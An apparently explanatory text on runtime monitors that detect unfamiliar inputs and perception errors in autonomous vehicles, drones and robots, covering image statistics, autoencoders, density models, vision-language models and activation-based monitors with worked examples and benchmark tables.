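- *Brightness* is the average grey value. A very low figure suggests underexposure and a very high one overexposure.
- *Saturation* is the average strength of the colours, which haze reduces.
- *Entropy* describes how widely the grey values spread. If $p(i)$ is the share of pixels with grey value $i$, the entropy is $-\tfrac{1}{8}\sum_{i=0}^{255} p(i)\log_2 p(i)$. An image of one uniform grey scores 0, and an image that uses all 256 values equally scores 1. Low contrast lowers the score.
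- *Edge amount* is the share of pixels at which a Laplace filter, which responds to abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, returns a value of at least 25. Blur lowers it.

Developers find the normal range of a property by computing the property for every training image and fitting a *beta distribution* to the values. This is a curve for quantities between 0 and 1 whose height at $x$ is proportional to $x^{\alpha-1}(1-x)^{\beta-1}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set where the curve peaks and how wide it is. Suppose the training images' brightness has a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The matching curve has $\alpha \approx 17$ and $\beta \approx 21$, and its middle 99% runs from about 0.25 to 0.66. The monitor rejects any image whose brightness falls outside that range. Dario and colleagues built the OOD monitor for their runway detector this way, and it rejects an image if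 any of the four properties is out of range.

The flight with the taped lens shows why checking one property is not enough. Brightness, saturation and entropy were much the same as on the other flights, but the edge amount never rose above 0.01 with the tape on and never fell below 0.1 without it. Any cut-off between those values would have separated the two sets of images. Three layers of tape are a severe fault, though, and a milder one, such as a thin smear of oil, might leave the edge amount between those values. An alarm from this monitor at least comes with a reason that a pilot or engineer can understand, such as "too few edges".

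### How false alarms add up

Each extra check adds false alarms. If $k$ independent checks each reject a share $a$ of normal images, together they reject

$$1-(1-a)^k$$

Four independent checks that each reject 1% of inputs together reject $1-0.99^4$, or 3.9%. If each rejects 2%, the total is 7.8%. A small design detail can cause this difference, because cutting off 1% at each end of a curve makes that check reject 2%.

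The four properties are not independent. Haze washes out colour, lowers contrast and softens edges, so several checks will tend to reject the same hazy images, which reduces the total share rejected. If each check rejects 1% of images, the total ranges from 1%, if all four reject the same images, to 4%, if no image is rejected by more than one check. At 2% per check, the range is 2% to 8%.

In the runway experiment, the monitor rejected about 19% of the uncorrupted test images. Dario and colleagues mention 1% as an example of a cut-off, but even if four checks each cut off 1% at both ends, they would together reject at most 8% of images distributed like the training data. The test images must therefore have differed from the training images, or the beta curves must have fitted badly. The first explanation is plausible because the training images came from 22 runways and the test images from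 79 others, and some of the test images also lay outside the ODD. A desert or coastline missing from the training sites could easily push saturation or edge amount out of range. Developers who choose a 1% cut-off should measure the resulting false-alarm rate on places that are not in the training data.

Separate checks also miss unusual combinations. To catch these, Torens and colleagues use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which takes into account how the properties vary together:

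$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

$x$ lists the properties of the new image, $\mu$ holds their averages over the training images, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each property varies and which ones rise and fall together. Suppose that entropy and edge amount have a correlation of 0.9. An image in which both are 1.5 standard deviations above average has an ordinary distance of 1.5. If entropy is 1.5 above and edge amount 1.5 below, neither value would trigger an alarm by itself, but the distance is 6.7. A camera that has lost focus might produce such an image, with plenty of contrast and hardly any edges.

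### Autoencoders

Four averages over the whole image discard nearly all of its content. An autoencoder keeps more of it. Its first half, the encoder $e$, turns an image $x$ into a much shorter list of numbers called a *code*, and its second half, the decoder $g$, rebuilds the image from the code. Developers train both halves to make the reconstruction error

$$\lVert x - g(e(x)) \rVert^2$$

small on the training images, and the monitor rejects a new image if its error is too large.

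The reconstruction error can miss unfamiliar inputs, as a toy example shows. Suppose that each "image" consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, and that the two are always equal in the training data. An autoencoder can then use their average as the code and rebuild both numbers from it. It encodes the input (0.9, 0.1) as 0.5 and decodes that as (0.5, 0.5), and the error of 0.32 shows that the input is unfamiliar. The input (3, 3) is much further from the training data, yet the decoder rebuilds it perfectly. Its code, 3, can still be detected because it lies well outside the range of the training codes. Some monitors therefore look for outliers among the codes, and in 2018 Denouden and co-authors proposed adding the Mahalanobis distance of the code to the reconstruction error.

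Real autoencoders also rebuild smooth images more easily than detailed ones, so fog, which removes detail, can lower the reconstruction error instead of raising it.

Researchers have used autoencoders on more than single photographs. Guérin and colleagues cite work by Cai and Koutsoukos, who used a variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a range of likely codes, to detect abnormal rain in a simulator. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a robot monitor that uses an autoencoder to check whether a predicted future state is out of distribution, which could give the robot time to avoid it.

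### Density models

A *density model* estimates how densely the training data fill each part of the input space. The monitor computes the density $p(x)$ at a new input, usually as a logarithm, and rejects the input if the result is too low. A *Gaussian mixture* builds the density from several bell-shaped clusters:

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Each cluster has a weight $\pi_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a covariance $\Sigma_k$. One cluster might hold sunny approaches and another overcast ones.

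A *normalizing flow* can represent more complicated shapes. It is a network $h$ that stretches and bends the data until they follow a standard bell curve, in such a way that every step can be reversed. The density is then

$$p(x) = \mathcal{N}(h(x) \mid 0, I)\cdot\left|\det \frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right|$$

The last factor corrects for the stretching, since a region that the network expands was more crowded beforehand.

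*RC-NF* (2026) uses a flow to monitor a robot arm controlled by a network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The flow learns how the arm and the objects it handles normally move relative to each other, and detects anomalies within 100 milliseconds. It uses the arm's measured position rather than the network's commands, but those commands have already affected the position, so either an unfamiliar situation or a network error may cause an alarm.

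Density models can assign higher densities to unfamiliar inputs than to inputs like their training data, a serious flaw in what once looked like the most principled approach. Nalisnick and co-authors found this in 2018 when they trained several kinds of density model, including flows, on CIFAR-10's small photographs of animals and vehicles and tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models gave the house numbers higher densities than CIFAR-10's own test photographs. A monitor that rejected low-density inputs would therefore have been more likely to reject the CIFAR-10 photographs than the house numbers.

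Part of the explanation is that, in high dimensions, a model can assign a high density to inputs it would almost never generate. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose a model has learned that each number independently follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The squares of the numbers in a typical input then add up to about 3,072, while those in an input whose numbers vary only half as much add up to about 768. The logarithm of the density is a constant minus half this sum, so it is about 1,152 higher for the second input. The density is greatest at the centre, but the centre takes up so little space that almost no data lie there. Images of house numbers resemble the second input because their pixel values have a similar average to those of CIFAR-10 but vary less. They are also smoother, and smooth images tend to receive high densities because each pixel is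 easy to predict from its neighbours.

Researchers proposed several repairs over the next two years. One rejects densities that are unusually high as well as unusually low. Another divides the density by that of a second model that captures only background and texture, so that the smoothness largely cancels out. A third corrects for image complexity, measured by the size of the compressed file. *Likelihood regret*, a repair for variational autoencoders, measures how much the density of one image would improve if the encoder were retuned for that image alone. The improvement should be small for familiar images and large for strange ones, but the monitor has to retune the encoder at runtime, which is slow. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* that comparative studies found likelihood regret better than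 a plain variational autoencoder at detecting covariate shift in driving scenes.

### Pretrained vision networks

Keser and colleagues model image features instead of pixels. They pass each image through a general-purpose vision network that other researchers have already trained on a large, varied set of images, then fit the density model to the resulting features. In their view, an autoencoder trained only on a limited set of driving images usually learns features that are too poor for the task.

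The reference set is the training part of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The table shows how often monitors that combine one of three of these networks with a normalizing flow accepted unfamiliar images when set to accept 95% of ordinary ones. Grounding DINO is an object detector that takes text prompts, and CLIP was trained on images paired with captions. Each network comes in several sizes, and the table includes one version of each.

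| Pretrained network | Real obstacles on the road | Objects added by software | Light artificial fog | Heavy artificial fog | Real rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 16% | 2% | 36% | 0% | 35% |
| CLIP | 37% | 43% | 67% | 21% | 22% |
| DINOv2 | 46% | 69% | 83% | 54% | 58% |

Grounding DINO's results are good for a monitor that uses no information about the model it protects. Its broad training seems to matter most for detecting added objects. A network of the same design, trained only on the older ImageNet collection, accepted 53% of the images with added objects, compared with 2% for Grounding DINO. All three networks detected light fog less reliably than heavy fog. Grounding DINO detected every image with artificial raindrops on the lens, but missed about a third of those in which real rain fell on the street and the lens was clear.

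Some of these scores may overstate how well the monitors detect obstacles. The pictures of real obstacles come from a different collection, and although its conditions resemble those of Cityscapes, a monitor could recognise small differences in camera or street instead of the obstacle. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained a detector to tell clean roads in Cityscapes from damaged roads in another collection, and they attribute its AUROC of close to 1 mainly to the change of camera and location. The detector also raised false alarms on lane markings. The images with added objects avoid the change of camera, but the editing software may leave traces that a monitor could recognise instead.

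### Vision-language models

A familiarity score does not show what is strange about an image. Many hazards are also ordinary objects in the wrong place, such as traffic lights carried on a truck or a stop sign printed on a billboard. Dario and colleagues count these unusual interactions as semantic shift. A *vision-language model*, which gives written answers to written questions about a picture, can in principle recognise them because it has learned what normally belongs on a road from a vast number of pictures and texts.

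The wording of the prompt strongly affects how many anomalies a model catches. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 62% of anomalous scenes when asked only whether the scene was anomalous. It caught 90% when told to first describe the street, the infrastructure, the moving objects and the environment in turn. A version with further-tuned prompts took five queries and 17.8 seconds per image, which is far too long for a moving car.

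The researchers therefore used Gemini to label thousands of real driving images, corrected many of the labels by hand, and trained a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to give the verdict in one step. This training raised the model's accuracy from 55%, barely better than guessing, to 93.8%.

Runwal and colleagues tested a model that had no such training for the task. Their observer runs Cosmos-Reason1-7B, NVIDIA's model for robotics, beside the driving software and hands over to a backup system when it reports an anomaly. It looks at five frames from the last five seconds of video. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, gave the larger Qwen3.8-27B short generated videos and asked for a verdict from the video alone. The three studies used different test material, so the table does not rank the models:

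| Model | Test material | Anomalies caught | Normal cases rejected | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained for the task | 1,020 real driving photographs | 91% | 3% | 0.08 s |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B, 16-bit | Clips from UK driving-test practice | 77% | 47% | 0.49 s |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B, compressed to 4 bits | The same clips | 11% | 10% | 0.44 s |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 235 generated clips | 54% | 7% | 62 s |

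The score in the first row is impressive, but it partly measures how well the small model learned to agree with the process that produced its training labels. The test labels came from the same process, in which people checked labels that started as Gemini's answers. In addition, half of the test scenes were anomalous. If one scene in a thousand were anomalous, only about 3% of the alarms from a monitor with these rates would be correct.

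A test set can also inflate precision. Runwal and colleagues set a precision target of 80% and report that their system meets it, with 82.8%. They measured this on still images of roads, 79% of which showed damage, and the model wrongly rejected 38% of the undamaged ones. On video, its precision was 37.8%.

A monitor's delay matters as much as its accuracy. At 30 metres per second, a car covers about 2 metres in 0.08 seconds, 15 metres in half a second and almost 2 kilometres in 62 seconds. The observer's real delay can be longer than half a second, because a new five-second window starts only every two seconds. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the time a monitor takes for diagnosis may cause the collision it should prevent.

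Adejumo and colleagues also built a more accurate version, which caught 77% of the anomalies. It works out from the video what a driver should do and compares this with how the car actually moved, so it goes beyond monitoring the input. Monitors that judge only the scene cannot detect whether the car responded safely. For example, a billboard with a stop sign on it is equally strange whether the car drives past harmlessly or brakes dangerously hard on a motorway.

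### A second network to trust

Monitors of this kind make the system's safety depend on another network that nobody has verified. The third row of the table shows how this can go wrong. To save memory and time, engineers often store a network's numbers with fewer bits. When Runwal and colleagues compressed Cosmos to 4 bits with NF4, a common method, it missed 59 of 66 hazards on video, up from 15. On still images, the same 4-bit version had done slightly better than an 8-bit one, so a test on still images alone would not have revealed the problem. Overall accuracy on video also rose, from 60% to 69%, because the compressed model answered "normal" to almost everything and most clips were normal. The researchers conclude that the observer must not serve as the only safety layer.

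Using a pretrained network can also change which data a new image is compared with. The four statistics and the autoencoder compare it with the monitored model's training data, as do Keser and colleagues, who use features from a pretrained network. When a vision-language model is only asked a question about the image, its answer depends on its own training data, which its users may never have seen. It may flag a scene that was common in the monitored model's training data, or accept one that was absent from it. This makes it an OOD monitor for the wrong distribution, though it may still be useful if the same scenes are difficult for both networks.

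### Why distance has no single meaning

All these methods assume that it makes sense to call an image far from the training data. One exact version of the idea uses the *convex hull*, the set of all points that can be made by averaging training examples:

$$\left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i \; : \; w_i \ge 0,\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1 \right\}$$

In two dimensions, the convex hull of a set of points is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A model *interpolates* when a new input falls inside the hull of the training data and *extrapolates* when it falls outside. The hull would be a convenient test for a monitor if ordinary inputs fell inside it and strange ones outside.

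Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue from theory and experiments that in more than about 100 dimensions a new input almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data, even if it comes from the same source. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the geometric reason, which is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its surface. The outer 5% of a disc's radius holds about 10% of its area, but in a 100-dimensional ball it holds 99.4% of the volume. Each new point is therefore likely to lie near the edge, outside the hull of the other points.

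According to *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020), the hull becomes useless once the dimensions outnumber the examples, as they do for the runway detector. Its 6,410 training images span a flat slice of at most 6,409 dimensions within a space of more than three million, and a new image will practically never land exactly on that slice. Compressing the images helps only somewhat, since *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification requires considerable extrapolation even with only 64 features per image. Guérin and colleagues base their strict reading, that only the training images are certainly in-distribution, on the result of Balestriero and his co-authors.

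An ordinary test image and a picture of open sea both lie outside the hull, so a monitor has to measure how far outside they are, and the result depends on how distance is defined. If distance is measured on pixel values, brightening an image slightly can move it further than adding a vehicle to the runway. Raising every value by 5 in a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with values from 0 to 255, moves the image by about 8,900, though few people would notice the change. Adding a vehicle 40 pixels wide and 40 high that changes the values beneath it by 100 moves the image by only about 6,900.

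Better features change how a monitor measures an input's similarity to the training data, but they still allow more than one measure. The choice can greatly affect which inputs the monitor accepts. In the benchmark by Keser and colleagues, a monitor that used the average similarity to the training images accepted 83% of the images with added objects, while the flow accepted 2% with the same Grounding DINO features.

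### What no monitor can learn from normal data alone

More training data will not always settle where the boundary lies. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), which extends 2022 work by Fang and others, proves that in several settings no algorithm can learn OOD detection reliably. It uses the standard of *probably approximately correct* learning, as does the theory of learned ODD monitors.

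Suppose a monitor measures only the brightness of an image, and the brightness of familiar images is spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. If all unfamiliar images have a brightness between 0.8 and 0.9, the best monitor accepts everything from 0.3 to 0.7 and makes no mistakes. If the unfamiliar images instead show runways under repair and have a brightness between 0.6 and 0.7, the same monitor misses all of them. It would do better to reject that band, although it would then also reject a quarter of the familiar images. The training images are identical in both cases, so a developer cannot tell from them which monitor to build, however many there are.

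Fang and colleagues point out that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. In the example, the trouble comes from the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images, and a monitor that uses more than brightness might separate them. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the earlier theory highly pessimistic and relax its standard for learnability. A task is *uniformly* learnable if a single number of training examples is enough for every case the theory allows, and *non-uniformly* learnable if that number may differ from case to case. They show that several negative results become positive under the non-uniform standard, and they give algorithms for the learnable cases.

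This distinction matters in practice. A monitor could accept any input within a certain radius of a training example and shrink the radius as examples accumulate. If there is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the radius will eventually become smaller than the gap, and the monitor will work. But the developer does not know how wide the gap is, so they cannot tell whether they have collected enough data. *How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer* (2024) extends this work with necessary and sufficient conditions for fixed-depth or fixed-width transformers, the network design behind most language models.

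Every OOD monitor therefore relies on an assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like, even if its developers never wrote it down. The four image statistics rely on unfamiliar images having an unusual overall appearance. A test with one kind of unfamiliar image checks the monitor's assumption only for that kind. The ODIN detector, for example, could miss 4% of one collection and half of another at the same threshold.

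### What these monitors catch and miss

Input monitors work best when a disturbance affects the whole image. Such disturbances include bad exposure, heavy fog, strong blur and many of the sensor faults in the survey by Ferreira and colleagues, such as electronic noise. Under artificial noise, the runway monitor's four statistics flagged practically every image that the detector misread, but under mild and moderate frosted blur they flagged fewer than a fifth of them. For gross faults, the statistics also have the advantage that they need little computation and are easy to inspect.

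New objects are much harder for these monitors to detect. A 40-by-40-pixel object covers 0.15% of a runway image, so even changing it from pure black to pure white would alter the average brightness by only 0.0015. In the brightness example above, the normal variation between images is about 50 times as large. Pretrained networks detect many such objects, but Grounding DINO still accepted one in six images with real obstacles while rejecting one in twenty ordinary images. Vision-language models recognise unusual scenes better than unusual lighting. In tests by Brusnicki and colleagues, the trained model missed fewer than 10% of the anomalies in most categories, and failure rates tended to fall when a scene was abnormal in several respects. Conditions such as fog and lighting were the hardest category for every version they tested.

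Any monitor that judges one image at a time can miss gradual change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* contrasts a lighting failure in a warehouse, which changes a robot's images at once, with plant growth around a farm robot, which changes them over weeks. No single image of a slightly taller crop looks unusual, but the share of rejected images may rise slowly. If a monitor normally rejects 4% of images, it should reject about 40 in a sample of 1,000 taken on different days. A count of 70 would be almost five standard deviations above the expected number if the images were independent. Such a drift is a reason to retrain the model and the monitor and to revise the safety case.

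## Monitors that read the model's internal states

Some monitors read a network's *activations*, the values its neurons produce for an image. Unlike an OOD monitor, such a monitor may detect an error on an image that looks ordinary. Most of these monitors belong to the feature-based family of OMS monitors.

### A record of normal activations

Developers build the monitor after training and leave the model unchanged:

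1. They run the labelled training images through the finished model.
2. For each image $x$, they record the activations at a chosen layer as a list of $d$ numbers, $h(x)$.
3. They summarise the lists for the images that the model read correctly, usually with a separate summary for each class.
4. In operation, the monitor compares $h(x)$ for each new image with the summary for the class that the model has just predicted, and raises an alarm if the two do not match.

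*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) explains that this procedure relies on an assumption about layers close to the output. These layers respond to the content of an image, so their activations should be similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes. If a classifier labels an image "runway" but its activations are unlike those for any runway image in the training data, there is less reason to trust the label.

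### On/off patterns

Many networks apply the *ReLU* function in their hidden layers, which replaces every negative value with zero. A neuron is then either on, with a positive value, or off. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, reduce each image to this information:

$$p_i(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h_i(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

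They measure how much two patterns differ by the *Hamming distance*, the number of neurons that are on in one and off in the other:

$$H(p,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} |p_i - q_i|$$

The distance between the patterns 1011 and 1001 is 1. For each class, the monitor stores the pattern of every training image that the model classified correctly, and all patterns within distance $\gamma$ of any of these. It raises an alarm if a new image produces a pattern outside this set.

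The set grows quickly as the allowed distance increases. In a layer of 40 neurons, each pattern has 820 others within a distance of 2. Cheng and colleagues therefore store the set as a *binary decision diagram*, a compact graph of yes-or-no questions about the neurons. To widen the set by one step, the software lets each neuron in turn take either value. Widening the pattern 001, for example, adds 101, 011 and 000. Checking a new pattern takes at most one question per neuron, however many patterns the diagram holds.

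Such diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. In a larger layer, developers can limit monitoring to the neurons that most affect the score of the predicted class. For the last hidden layer, these are usually the neurons with the largest weights leading to that class.

The researchers tested the monitor on a classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two columns and the classifier's error rate of 1.19%.

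| Distance allowed, $\gamma$ | Images rejected | Alarms that were right | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

At the most tolerant setting, the monitor misses five in six errors, although it raises no alarm on 99.4% of images and nearly a third of its alarms are correct. On a second network, which classifies German traffic signs, the researchers monitored only the stop sign. With $\gamma = 3$, 54.5% of the alarms were correct. This figure is very uncertain because the published percentages match a sample of 240 images with only 11 alarms, 6 of them for errors.

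Cheng and colleagues argue that their monitor should be easier to certify than a statistical one because it raises an alarm only when the stored set does not contain the new pattern. But the model's answer can still be correct when the pattern is new. With $\gamma = 0$, 89% of the alarms on MNIST were for digits that the classifier had identified correctly.

On/off patterns also ignore how strongly a neuron responds, so values of 0.1 and 50 count as the same. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses several bits per neuron to record which of several intervals the value falls in. But the Hamming distance no longer has a physical meaning once one neuron takes up several bits, as *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) explains.

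### Boxes

Henzinger and colleagues keep the actual values and record only their range. For each class and each neuron $i$, the monitor stores the lowest value $l_i$ and the highest value $u_i$ that occurred among correctly classified training images. It accepts a new image if

$$l_i \le h_i(x) \le u_i \quad \text{for every } i = 1, \dots, d$$

These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. If a class forms two separate groups, such as sunny and overcast approaches, a single box around both can be too large because it also covers the empty space between them. The researchers therefore first split each class into clusters and draw a box around each one. The monitor accepts an image if its neuron values fall inside any box of the predicted class.

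By construction, the monitor never rejects an image used to draw its boxes. It would also never reject a correct prediction if the boxes covered every value that images of the known classes can produce, but developers cannot be sure that they do. The traffic-sign collection had too few training images, under 1,000 per class, so the researchers enlarged its boxes by 10% to reduce false alarms. On MNIST, with five digits used for training and the other five held back as unfamiliar, enlarging the boxes by 9% eliminated false alarms.

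Checking a box takes two comparisons per neuron. On MNIST, the box monitor read four layers and processed 10,000 images in 2 seconds. The decision-diagram monitor took 17 seconds for one layer of 40 neurons and ran out of memory on a layer of 84. Building the boxes is slower than using them, as clustering the MNIST activations took almost 160 seconds.

The researchers also tried more precise shapes called "octagons", which add a diagonal limit for every pair of neurons. Octagons on one layer detected fewer unfamiliar digits than plain boxes on four layers, raised more false alarms and took 121 seconds instead of 2.

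The researchers acknowledge that an unfamiliar image can still produce activations inside a box, and they suggest running another kind of detector alongside.

### Distances to the training features

A box monitor gives the same result for every point inside the box. Distance-based monitors compute a score that rises as the activations move away from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance, introduced above for image statistics, also works on activations. Ferreira and colleagues describe a version that Lee and co-authors published in 2018, which fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the activations of each class. The formula is the same, except that $h(x)$ replaces the image properties and the average activations of a class replace the overall averages. Lee and co-authors combined scores from early and late layers.

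This works well only if each class forms a single rounded cluster. A *nearest-neighbour* monitor makes no such assumption. It finds the $k$ training images whose activations are closest to those of the new image and averages the squared distances:

$$s_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert h(x) - h(x_{(j)}) \rVert^2$$

Here $x_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th closest training image. The monitor has to keep all the training activations, or a sample of them, in memory. Both methods also need a threshold, whereas a box monitor has one built in.

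### One misread training image

A classifier usually misclassifies a few of its own training images, and including or excluding them when building a monitor can change the monitor's output. Suppose the monitored layer has two neurons. Three correctly classified training images of runways produced the activations (2.0, 0.5), (2.6, 0.9) and (3.1, 0.7). A fourth runway image, misclassified as a road, produced (0.4, 2.2). In operation, the classifier classifies a new image with activations (1.2, 1.5) as a runway.

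The box around the three correct points runs from 2.0 to 3.1 for the first neuron and from 0.5 to 0.9 for the second. The new point lies outside this box, so the monitor rejects the image. If the box must also include the point from the misread image, the ranges become 0.4 to 3.1 and 0.5 to 2.2. The box is then about ten times as large and mostly empty, and the monitor accepts the new image.

| Monitor | Built from the three correct points | Built from all four points |
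|---|---|---|
| On/off pattern | Accepts | Accepts |
| Box | Rejects | Accepts |
| Mahalanobis distance | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Distance to the nearest training point | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The on/off monitor accepts the image either way because both neurons are on in every case. The Mahalanobis distance falls almost tenfold, since the misread point shifts the average and stretches the cluster towards the new image. The distance to the nearest point hardly changes. Each of the three correct points is within 0.73 of another, so a threshold slightly above 0.73 would reject the new image in both cases.

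Guérin and colleagues tested the effect on real networks. One of their classifiers had misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and in a two-dimensional projection of its activations, many of these images lay far from the rest of their class. For each network, they built one version of a simple box monitor, with one box per class, from all the training images and another from only the correctly classified ones. They compared the two versions in 54 scenarios, pairing each of 27 collections of unfamiliar or altered images with two network designs, and scored them by the model errors they caught.

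| Training images used | Mean recall | Mean precision |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Correctly classified only | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The gain in recall is small but consistent across the scenarios ($p = 2.6 \times 10^{-9}$). The drop in precision is also consistent ($p = 0.0016$) but too small to appear in the rounded averages. The two-neuron example exaggerates the effect because it has so few points and dimensions. In a real layer, a new image has to fit every neuron's range, and one misread photograph rarely widens all of those ranges.

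Excluding misread images adds no runtime overhead, and Cheng's and Henzinger's groups had already done so. The experiment covered only the box monitor, which needs no threshold. The researchers expect excluding misread images to help when developers choose thresholds for other monitors, but they did not test this.

### Networks trained on the model's errors

The monitors described so far learn only what normal activations look like. An *introspection* monitor learns from the model's mistakes as well. Developers run labelled images through the model and mark each one with $e = 1$ if the answer was wrong and $e = 0$ if it was right. They then train a second, usually much smaller network $g$ to predict these marks from the activations. The standard training objective is to minimise

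$$-\sum_{j} \Big[ e_j \log g(h(x_j)) + (1-e_j)\log\big(1-g(h(x_j))\big) \Big]$$

which penalizes the monitor heavily for assigning a low error probability to an image that the model misread. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm when $g(h(x))$ exceeds a threshold.

This approach targets errors directly, so it need not raise alarms for unusual but harmless activations. However, it needs examples of the model's mistakes, which can be scarce. A classifier that misclassifies 127 of 50,000 training images provides few examples, and they may not resemble the errors it makes on new images. Developers can instead collect mistakes from held-out data, but they cannot then use the same data to test the monitor. The monitor also has no examples of failures that first occur in operation.

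### Several objects in one image

An object detector may report ten objects in one image, some correctly and others incorrectly. A monitor can check each reported object separately by reading the activations behind it. *BAM* (2024) does this using boxes in activation space for Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies each one. Unlike several earlier methods, it does not require changes to the detector's design or training objective.

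*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared such monitors on three detectors trained on PASCAL-VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. It used two new test sets of 1,000 images each. The "near" set shows objects that resemble the training classes but do not belong to them, and the "far" set shows clearly different objects or scenes with no recognisable objects. Every object a detector reports in these images is therefore an error. The table gives the share of these errors that each monitor accepted when set to accept 95% of detections in ordinary images.

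| Detector | Test set | Mahalanobis | Boxes | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | Near | 67% | 49% | 57% |
| YOLOv10 | Far | 79% | 63% | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN | Near | 50% | 63% | 59% |
| Faster R-CNN | Far | 56% | 47% | 42% |
| RT-DETR | Near | 49% | 39% | 40% |
| RT-DETR | Far | 53% | 50% | 49% |

The box and nearest-neighbour monitors did better than the detector's largest softmax score in every row of the table, but the best result still leaves 39% of the false detections in place. The ranking of the monitors also changes from one detector to another. Wu and colleagues ran the same comparison on BDD-100K, a driving dataset, but their published figures for Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR are identical to four decimal places, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

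Retraining the detector prevented more false detections than monitoring it did. The researchers collected about 2,000 images of objects similar to the training classes and trained the detectors to treat those objects as background. On the near set, the original YOLO model for BDD-100K produced 701 false detections. A nearest-neighbour monitor reduced this to 363, retraining alone to 133, and the two together to 80. Retraining lowered the detector's average precision on ordinary driving images by about one percentage point.

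### Flawed test sets

The new test sets were necessary because the usual ones contain labelling errors. Researchers had labelled whole images as unfamiliar, assuming they contained no objects from the training classes. If cars are a training class and one of these images contains a car, a detector that finds the car is right, and so is a monitor that accepts the detection. The benchmark, however, counts this as an error that the monitor missed.

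Wu and colleagues searched a widely used set of 1,852 supposedly unfamiliar images with a detector that recognises more than 500 categories. They found 220 objects of known classes in 104 of the images. These objects made up about 13% of everything the tested detectors reported. Removing the affected images lowered the monitors' measured share of missed errors by 9.9 percentage points for PASCAL-VOC and 5.6 points for BDD-100K, so the monitors in earlier studies had looked worse than they were.

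Conversely, about 17% of the ordinary test images in BDD-100K and 9% of those in PASCAL-VOC contain at least one object of an unknown class. If the detector mistakes a camel for a horse and the monitor rejects the detection, the benchmark wrongly records a false alarm. Setting the threshold to accept 95% of detections in these images therefore makes the monitor more tolerant than it should be. Both estimates depend on the large detector used for the search, which also makes mistakes.

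Odd-looking members of known classes, such as birds with rare shapes or colours, have a similar effect on the threshold. Without them, the share of errors that a nearest-neighbour monitor missed on the older test set fell from 54% to 45%. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting both figures. The 54% figure is more relevant to a safety case, because a deployed system will also encounter unusual birds, and a monitor that rejects them reduces availability.

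### Objects that the detector misses

A monitor that checks each reported object cannot catch an object that the detector misses. For a car or a landing drone, such a miss can be the most dangerous error. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that most benchmarks score only how well a monitor identifies wrong detections, so an unknown object that the detector ignores does not affect the score. In some test images, the detector reports nothing.

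A monitor can still look for signs of a missed object in the activations for the whole scene. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, built one for CenterPoint, a network that locates road users in laser scans. The monitor works in three steps:

1. It takes the activation maps from selected layers. Each layer has 128 or 256 *channels*, and each channel is a grid of values that covers the area around the car.
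2. It reduces every channel to five numbers: the average, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version reads two layers and obtains $5 \times (128 + 256) = 1{,}920$ numbers per scan.
3. A small network takes these numbers for the current scan and the three before it, a span of 1.5 seconds, and estimates the probability that the detector has missed something.

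The researchers trained this network on CenterPoint's mistakes in the NuScenes driving dataset, so it is an introspection monitor. They counted a scan as containing an error if at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side had no matching detection within 3 metres. Of the 6,019 test scans, 15% contained an error.

| Monitor | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% recall |
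|---|---|---|
| Detector's highest confidence score | 0.436 | 96% |
| Nearest neighbours, $k = 50$ | 0.617 | 87% |
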